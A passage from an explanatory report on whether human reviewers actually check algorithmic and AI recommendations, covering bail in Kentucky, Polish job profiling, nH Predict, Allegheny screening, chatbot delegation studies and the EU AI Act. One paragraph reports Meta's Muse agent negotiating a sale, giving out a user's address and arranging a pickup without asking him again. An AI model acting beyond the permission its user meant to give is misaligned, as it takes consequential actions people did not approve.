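This number settles at *E* = *n*/*c*, where reviewers remove as many errors as retraining adds. Suppose that the system starts with 20 wrong rejections and each new version adds 3. If one employer's reviewers catch one error in four, the total falls towards 12. If another's catch one in twenty, perhaps because of a higher quota, it climbs towards 60. The same retraining method therefore helps the first employer and harms the second.

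The developer's tests would not reveal the difference. If the developer checks each new version against the records, it finds 3 disagreements per 100 applicants at each employer and reports 97% accuracy. It misses the other errors because the records contain them too. Testing against real outcomes instead of past decisions solves only part of the problem, since an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A more reliable check is to have people assess a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation, but this requires staff who can still assess cases without it.

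### Chatbots and personal agents

Individuals can also get used to handing over choices, such as whether to refinance a mortgage, to a chatbot, even with no manager setting them a quota. Researchers can now study this in records of actual conversations. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most earlier research measured intentions or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in consequential decisions.

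*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini et al., 2026) analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 volunteers in the United States and India from August to October 2025. Half of the Americans and 44% of the Indians had discussed financial services at least once. The study classified these conversations by whether the user wanted AI to inform a decision, shape it or act on it, and a conversation could fall into more than one category. AI helped shape a decision in 58.6% of the American conversations and 49.7% of the Indian ones, for example by comparing products or planning how to pay off debts. Users asked it to act in only 0.3% and 0.1% respectively.

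The figures for action are low partly because chatbots were limited in what they could do in 2025. The histories also show what people asked for, but rarely whether they followed the answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for three potential harms: users coming to believe falsehoods, handing over moral judgements, and handing over actions that should express their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

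Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner at every turn and apparently sent its words unchanged. About 0.018% of all conversations contained evidence that people had acted against their own values. Some told Claude they regretted sending a message it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true share is probably higher, because few people tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

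Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. Developers use human feedback to train chatbots, so a version of the retraining loop is possible here. People could reward directive answers, and later models would then give more of them. Sharma and colleagues did not show that this had happened. They found that conversations with this potential for harm became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not determine why. They also accept that some people may simply want to defer to the chatbot.

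Some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) said that handing decisions to a chatbot helped them choose correctly, while people who watched others do so were concerned. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, found that many would let it do much of the work but wanted to make the final decision themselves.

Personal agents test that preference because they can carry out what a chatbot would only suggest. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta reveals its AI agent* that Meta launched Muse in September 2026 to shop, send emails and plan trips. OpenAI launched its Dots agents the same month and, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, extended them to Plus subscribers on 2 December.

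Meta and OpenAI both currently ask the user to approve each purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse must ask for approval even if the shopper has connected the shop and saved a card. With Dots, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

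A shopper who approves a purchase at the checkout has the final say, but by then the AI agent has made much of the decision. The agent may compare 50 coats and present one. The shopper can decline it, but she has not seen the other 49, and to choose among them she must do the search she wanted to avoid. The proposed coat is also the default, which makes her more likely to accept it.

Standing permission goes further, because the agent can act without asking each time. In late September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto was using Meta's Muse agent to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a collection. Robb did not know anyone was coming, and the buyer left without the keyboard after about 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) traces this to a setting that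 let Muse answer messages. Robb had expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. When Sood described the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), Meta was still investigating whether the agent had exceeded its permissions.

If a chatbot only drafts a reply, the buyer receives nothing unless the user sends it. If the user has given the chatbot standing permission to send replies, the reply goes out unless he intervenes, and he may not know there is a reply to stop. This is automation rather than a de facto prescription. The user made his only choice when he changed the setting, before he knew who would write or what they would ask, and as a result a stranger waited outside his building.

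### When dependence does no harm

Much dependence on technology is harmless, and some of it gives people more control over their lives. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide and act according to one's own values, and they distinguish autonomy in a single domain from autonomy overall. A programmer who relies on AI may lose some of her ability to write code unaided, but if she can build more of what she wants with it, she has less autonomy in coding and more overall. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about navigators who can no longer steer by the stars but have GPS.

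Buijsman and colleagues consider losing autonomy in making decisions or forming one's values much more serious than losing it in coding or mental arithmetic. A person needs those abilities to judge whether a tool serves her goals. On this view, the Robb case and the regretted messages are troubling because people handed over this more serious kind of autonomy. People also need to know when a tool is failing. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, but AI systems often give no comparable sign that an answer is unreliable.

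The argument is weaker for a reviewer than for a programmer, because the reviewer makes decisions about other people. The Polish figures do not show that doctors find more adenomas with software than they used to find without it, and software sometimes fails, so patients have reason to mind if doctors lose the skill. A clerk who can no longer assess a jobseeker without the computer's profile may save time and find her work easier, but the jobseeker suffers if the profile is wrong.

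## How can one tell that advice has become the decision?

An accepted recommendation looks the same in the records whether the reviewer agreed with it, couldn't judge it or was afraid to refuse it. To find out which, an organisation can count how often reviewers reject advice, how many wrong recommendations they correct and how many right ones they wrongly override. It can also time their work, compare decisions from before and after the system was introduced, or plant wrong recommendations and check which reviewers notice them.

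### Counting overrides and errors

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It is the easiest measure to get, because software can log every change, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers in each of two offices override 20. In the first office, 18 of the overrides correct wrong recommendations and two reverse right ones. That leaves 82 of the system's errors and adds two new ones, so 84 decisions are wrong. In the second office, only two overrides correct wrong recommendations and 18 reverse right ones. That leaves 98 of the system's errors and adds 18 new ones, so 116 decisions are wrong.

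| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Error-catch rate | 18 of 100 (18%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Right advice spoiled | 2 of 900 (0.2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions if everyone accepts | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 84 | 116 |

The second office would make fewer mistakes if its reviewers accepted every recommendation. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so 20 files picked at random would include two wrong ones on average, and the reviewers do no better than that. Reviewers can tell wrong advice from right only if their error-catch rate is higher than their override rate. In the first office, the error-catch rate is nine times the override rate, but reviewers still accept 82 of the 100 wrong recommendations.

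If *W* recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct *C* of them but wrongly override *S* right ones, the number of wrong decisions is *W* − *C* + *S*. For yes-or-no recommendations, review therefore reduces errors only if *C* is larger than *S*, meaning that more than half of the overrides must be of wrong advice. With three options, as in the Polish job centres, a clerk can also replace one wrong profile with another. The formula counts all errors equally, though a court might reasonably consider one kind much worse than another.

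*C* and *S* require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and outcomes often don't show this. If experts instead judge a sample of cases without seeing the advice, "wrong" means only that the system differed from those experts, who may also disagree with each other.

### Planted errors, time and outcomes

Planting wrong recommendations avoids this problem, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. It also needs relatively few cases. If reviewers catch 9 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 31%. That interval is wide, but it rules out the second office's 2% catch rate.

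The people running the test have to stop each planted recommendation before it affects anyone. Staff may become more careful if they know about the test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the system's own. Laboratory studies of reviewers often use the same method, but their participants rarely face a backlog or a supervisor.

The time a reviewer spends on a case is better evidence that she did not review it properly than that she did. If a file takes ten minutes to read and she closes it after one, she did not read it all. If she spends 20 minutes on it, she may have weighed the evidence, but she may also have spent most of that time filling in forms.

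None of these measures shows how much the advice influenced decisions, since reviewers might have made the same decisions without it. Decisions from before the advice was introduced give a rough idea of what they would have decided, but laws, budgets and caseloads often change at the same time. The comparison is much stronger if some similar cases are still decided without the advice after its introduction.

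### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky allows such a comparison because in 2011 it changed the advice its judges received without changing the predictions behind it. After an arrest, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist, mostly about criminal history. The checklist gave a score from 0 to 24 for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours, the officer presented the case and the risk level to a judge, usually by phone, and the judge set bail within minutes.

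From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Before the law took effect, judges set bail without money for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points.

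Judges followed the lenient recommendation in about 46% of cases and rejected it in roughly half. It still changed the outcome for about one defendant in seven, an effect one would miss by looking only at the override rate.

Albright checked the result by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, bail without money was 13.7 percentage points more common for those just below it. But there was already a 6.1-point gap before the law, because judges reacted to the words "moderate" and "high" and because defendants above the cut-off more often had a previous felony conviction. Subtracting that gap leaves 7.6 points attributable to the recommendation, almost half of the 16% rate for defendants just above the cut-off.

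The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, so part of the 7.6 points could come from judges who had not asked about it before. To estimate how much, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases (6.7/8.3). Correcting the old gap of 6.1 points for this raises it to 7.5, which lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2.

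The estimates rely on less than three months of data from before the law. They also assume that nothing else in June 2011 affected low- and moderate-risk defendants differently from high-risk ones.

Albright argues that the recommendation influenced judges who already knew the risk levels because it gave them cover. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the judge who weighs release against detention, this cover reduces her loss from a wrongful release from 1 to 0.7. She then releases a defendant if 0.7*p* ≤ 1 − *p*, so her threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. Here the recommendation reduces her loss from following it and being wrong, whereas in the original example it increased her loss from rejecting it and being wrong.

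The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Having to give even a two-word reason makes refusing slightly harder than accepting. Some judges may also have read the law as a sign that the public wanted more leniency, and changed their minds.

The effect did not last. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform in a 2018 paper, found that judges drifted back towards their old habits and that the law had increased actual releases only slightly. A defendant who has to pay may still get out by paying. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges for ignoring them. However, Kentucky switched to a different risk tool in mid-2013, so the return of old habits may not explain the whole decline.

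The average also hides the fact that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. A court that published a single override rate would not have noticed this gap. Albright attributes it mainly to differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice.

A count of judges' decisions can miss overrides made earlier by pretrial officers. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and visited sites across eight American jurisdictions, points out that these officers can override risk assessments too.

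### Profiling in Poland

Polish job centres had a far lower override rate. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors, the clerks who did the profiling, changed 0.58% of profiles. Although 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, they rarely did so. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. A counsellor who profiled all of them would have changed one or two results at a rate of 0.58%.

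Agreement with the software probably doesn't explain this. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices, and individual counsellors may have had a higher opinion of the system, but it would be odd if they had agreed with more than 99% of its results.

The software openly discouraged counsellors from changing a jobseeker's profile. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the justification for each one. The training handbook did allow counsellors to change a profile if the jobseeker's attitude seemed to contradict his answers. This made the override partly a way to catch people suspected of gaming the questions, so even the few recorded changes were not necessarily corrections of the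 software's mistakes.

Time per case is the clearest evidence that review was cursory. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this allowed at most 15 seconds per question, and they suspect that counsellors never asked some of them.

However, the 0.58% counts only open disagreement, and counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which answers to tick. For example, the 22 permitted obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Each answer carried points, so her choice could change the profile before the software displayed it. If she then accepted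 the result, the log recorded agreement.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as one reason why staff who were critical of the algorithm seldom overrode it. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, also reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to fit what the jobseeker expected. Nobody knows how common this was, so the override rate is only a minimum estimate of how often people shaped the outcome.

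This weakens the claim that the computer decided everything, but it does little to help the jobseeker. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from him, so he could not see what his counsellor had ticked. Some of the people Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know they had been profiled.

No one knows how often errors were caught in Poland, because no one has established which profiles were wrong. The profile was supposed to reflect "employment potential", which has no agreed measure. A person in the third profile who stayed unemployed might have found work with the help that the profile denied them. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska re-examined the algorithm in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). They note that when access to such systems is restricted, outsiders often cannot tell whether the statistical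 models were correctly applied.

### Nursing-home stays and nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is about whether the software only informed decisions. The tool estimates how many days of care, for instance in a nursing home, a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are a private form of the American public health insurance for older people.

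In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not grant one extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average of ten such patients, an employee could grant two extra days in total.

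Families of patients sued the same month. They alleged that nH Predict had overridden doctors' judgements and that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, describing it as a guide that helps families and care providers plan. It said it based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the insurance plan.

The 90% figure is the share of appeals that succeed, not the share of denials that are wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to almost 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower than 90%, but very sick patients may be less able to appeal,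 which would push it up. Some appeals may also succeed because of medical evidence that the insurer did not have at first.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the surviving claims depend on who actually made those decisions, which the ruling did not settle. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of a law article on such software, still described overturn rates of 90% for some widely used coverage algorithms as an allegation in litigation filings. It also cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, so the question matters well beyond one company.

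UnitedHealth's internal records could largely show whether the tool's predictions had become the decisions. If actual stays moved closer to the predictions when managers tightened the target from 3% to 1%, and neither the tool nor the mix of patients had changed, the target would be the likely cause. Staff notes could show how often someone wanted to extend a stay but gave up.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

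The child welfare service mentioned earlier, where staff often resisted wrong scores, is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used county records to give screeners a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

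For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, unintentionally planting errors in real cases. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those that screeners had seen. In 2020 they reported that screeners' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so the scores did influence them, but that wrong scores had influenced them less.

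This is good evidence that the screeners were not rubber-stamping. They did better than the second office in the worked example, whose overrides fell on wrong advice no more often than random overrides would have. But the screeners may still have missed most of the errors. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the tool's intended output, which can itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger.

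A 2022 study led by Hao-Fei Cheng compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm, but was 9% under the screeners. Accuracy is harder to compare because the county learns much less about the families it does not investigate. The smaller gap could mean that screeners corrected unfair scores, or that they missed some children who needed help.

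### Where advice prevailed

How hard it is to refuse a recommendation explains part of the difference between these cases. Kentucky's judges could refuse with two words and did so about half the time. Polish counsellors had to type a reason that the ministry might read, and changed about six profiles in 1,000. At naviHealth, if STAT's account is right, staff who departed from the prediction risked missing a target. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Allegheny's screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to refuse and still resisted wrong scores.

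The screeners could also weigh the score against the caller's account, which the tool did not use. A Kentucky judge heard the officer describe the alleged offence. But a Polish counsellor learned about the jobseeker largely through the same questions that produced the profile, and often had four minutes to ask them. Even a counsellor who did not fear her supervisor would have had little reason to think the result was wrong.

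Whether people followed the advice probably also depended on who wanted them to. The Polish profile was used to ration a small budget, and a shorter nursing-home stay saves an insurer money, so in both cases the organisation that employed the reviewers stood to gain if they followed the advice. Kentucky's legislature wanted more leniency, but it did not manage the judges, and a judge who followed the advice took the risk that a released defendant would commit a crime.

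The four cases differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most. A comparison of Polish job centres could have shown more, because they all used the same software under the same law. If the ministry had published override rates and interview times for each office, anyone could have checked whether counsellors with more time changed more profiles.

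## Does human review correct wrong recommendations?

Many governments allow public bodies to use algorithms as long as a person checks the results. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these checks rarely work and that requiring them can do harm. Later experiments mostly support the claim that people are poor at correcting algorithms, but they also suggest when people do better.

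### Green's argument

Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rely on a person to notice when the algorithm is wrong or biased, or when it fails to account for something important about the case.

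Green argues that human reviewers mostly can't correct wrong recommendations. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect, because an organisation can avoid them by having someone approve the output, and in most high-stakes public decisions a person already does. Officials who have real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommends releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

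None of the policies defines "meaningful" review. They suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But judges can already disagree, explanations do not reliably help people spot errors, and people rely on automated advice even after training and instructions to check it.

Green argues that if reviewers can't correct an algorithm, a rule that requires review makes a bad tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, because they remained free to overrule it. It upheld one defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences. Green advises courts that distrust a tool to have it improved or stop using it.

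Such rules also shift blame to the people with the least power. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but their department's leaders had chosen the system.

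The weakest step in Green's argument is the claim that people can't correct algorithms, which is usually true but has exceptions. Green acknowledges one of them, the Allegheny call screeners who resisted wrong risk scores. It is also debatable which overrides are mistakes. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may care more about preventing crime than its designers did. But this doesn't justify judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score.

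Even excellent reviewers would not resolve every objection to an AI system. If officers caught every false match, facial recognition would be more accurate, but people who object to police surveillance would still object to it, and they might have a harder time getting it banned.

### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, instead of relying on staff to correct it afterwards. The agency would first rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, however accurate the algorithm is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion, a well-tested algorithm could make it mostly or entirely by itself. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default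 and use the algorithm only if research shows that its help improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Researchers would test the algorithm with laypeople in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

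Under Green's proposal, a council can still approve a report as carelessly as a clerk approves a profile, although it would see far fewer reports than a clerk sees files and would vote in public. A review body may also lack power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Green's proposal avoids this problem only if the approving body can refuse approval.

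A small town can't easily pay for two rounds of experiments, so it may keep an old procedure that is worse than the algorithm. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but other reforms cost money too. Laboratory tests may also miss how staff use a tool after three years, when they have a quota to meet, so the later monitoring matters.

The proposal covers only public bodies, so it would not apply to private employers or insurers. Even an algorithm that deserves approval will get some cases wrong, and someone still has to find them, which institutional oversight does not do by itself.

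### An experiment on discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether reviewers would correct a discriminatory system. First, 528 Italians and Germans acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a sum of money, which was tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

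The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality to predict performance and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Participants knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

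The warning made no apparent difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women. This gender gap disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI participants favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it to choose applicants they preferred.

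The reviewers often rejected the AI's advice, but no more often when it came from the discriminatory system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

The pay may have discouraged participants from correcting the bias, because they earned money according to how well their chosen applicant performed and nothing for being fair. But real employers often set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

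The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. Reviewers in the two studies differed greatly in how often they followed the advice, but the bias affected decisions in both.

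### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

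These results are compatible. Suppose reviewers alone get 70 cases out of 100 right, a system alone gets 90 right, and the two together get 82 right. The combination does better than the reviewers alone but gets eight fewer cases right than the system alone. An organisation that compares the combination only with its old staff results would be pleased with the improvement and would not notice that the system does better without review.

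*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them reduced accuracy in decision tasks but improved results in content creation. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that most of the systems were classifiers that predate today's language models, and that results varied widely between experiments.

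Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked small samples of the agents' work. The October 2026 update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

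More capable AI has therefore not solved the problem. But the 0.35 is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it will tend to lag behind the newest models. It also covers tasks as different as writing and diagnosis, and does not separately measure how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation.

People may add little even when they don't see the machine's answer. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined forecasts that people and language models had made separately about how well new ventures would do. Adding the best human expert's forecasts to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone. The experts never saw the model's forecasts, so automation bias can't explain this result. They also couldn't discuss a forecast with the model, which might have helped.

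### What improves review

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice, a form of what psychologists call "cognitive forcing". Green cites two studies in which such measures improved decisions made with an algorithm. But the physicians who used CORA, the medical assistant described earlier, had all answered before seeing its advice, and wrong advice still led some of them to abandon correct answers.

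Deciding before seeing the recommendation also uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The caseworker in the earlier example needs 60 minutes to assess a file and 20 to look over a recommendation. If she assesses every file first, she is back to at most eight a day. If she assesses one file in ten first and only looks over the recommendation for the rest, she averages 24 minutes a file and finishes 20 a day. Her employer could also compare her first answers with her final decisions to see how often the advice changes her mind.

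Smaller caseloads give reviewers time to reject advice, but do not ensure that they know which advice to reject. Cutting the caseworker's quota from 20 files to 16 doubles the number of recommendations she has time to reject, but the office then needs 25% more caseworkers to handle the same number of files. Evidence that extra time helps is mixed. Defaults had less influence on people with more time, but in the tumour-cell experiment time pressure did not make doctors more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

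Another option is selective referral, in which the system decides cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to people. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and refers the 200 with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the errors. Reviewers would need 20,000 minutes to look over all 1,000, but only 12,000 to assess the 200 from scratch. If they correct 30 of the 60 errors and wrongly override five right recommendations, 75 final decisions are wrong, compared with 84 in the better of the two offices discussed earlier.

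However, nobody reviews the other 800 cases, and 40 people get a wrong decision that the system had rated as high-confidence. The 8,000 minutes saved would be enough to fully assess 133 of those cases, picked at random, which would show how common such errors are.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Referring cases to a person also requires a system that can detect which cases it can't handle reliably. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a mistaken assumption about oversight. It recommends building in explicit triggers for referral, for example when a benefit claimant's income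 records contradict the declared income.

Training alone has had disappointing results. Wrong advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had taken a course on AI. Green concludes from older research that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Human review may work better when reviewers find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies in a meta-analysis that had found no average gain from combining humans and AI over using the better of the two alone. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. Few of the experiments were designed to test feedback, so the finding is tentative. Feedback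 is also expensive or impossible in many offices.

Requiring staff to give reasons only when they override a recommendation, as in Poland, discourages overrides. Requiring reasons for acceptances as well removes this effect, but staff may then paste the same sentence into every file.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a test of whether a reason is more than a formality. The record should state what would have changed the decision, in a form that someone else can check. "The profile seems appropriate" fails this test, while "I would have chosen the second profile if his doctor expected him to recover within six months" passes because a supervisor can check the doctor's letter and how the clerk treated similar jobseekers.

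Lumbroso illustrates the need for reviewers to record their reasons with felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently for Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. The state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. Lumbroso's argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how many wrong recommendations a duty to record reasons would catch. An office could limit the extra work by asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the reviewer followed the recommendation.

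### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine, but these duties do not apply yet. According to *Better together*, oversight under Article 14 is mainly meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the article requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. How much oversight it needs depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and interrupt the system.

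The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual because it brings a psychological concept into a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between developers and deployers. Developers have to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but awareness may do little to reduce it. The students in the NASA simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate.

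How much Article 14 achieves will therefore depend on how regulators check compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two approaches. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have been trained, know that they tend to trust AI too much and have a stop button. Or the inspector could watch reviewers work for a set period to see whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. An office whose reviewers catch 2% of errors would fail this test, but it could still pass the checklist.

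Testing whether reviewers correct wrong recommendations requires an agreed right answer. This is easy to supply when a CV is attached to the wrong name, but harder when the possible error is discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that a developer may define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU courts judge discrimination largely by context. A reviewer who rejects a ranking that meets the developer's measure may be protecting applicants' rights or may be mistaken, and an inspector can't tell which from the measure alone.

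*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, such as whether a reviewer can correct the software's misreading of a CV or change a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions. Both matter to the 290 applicants in the earlier hiring example, because a recruiter could not help them by only rejecting the top-ranked candidates.

### The Dutch guidance

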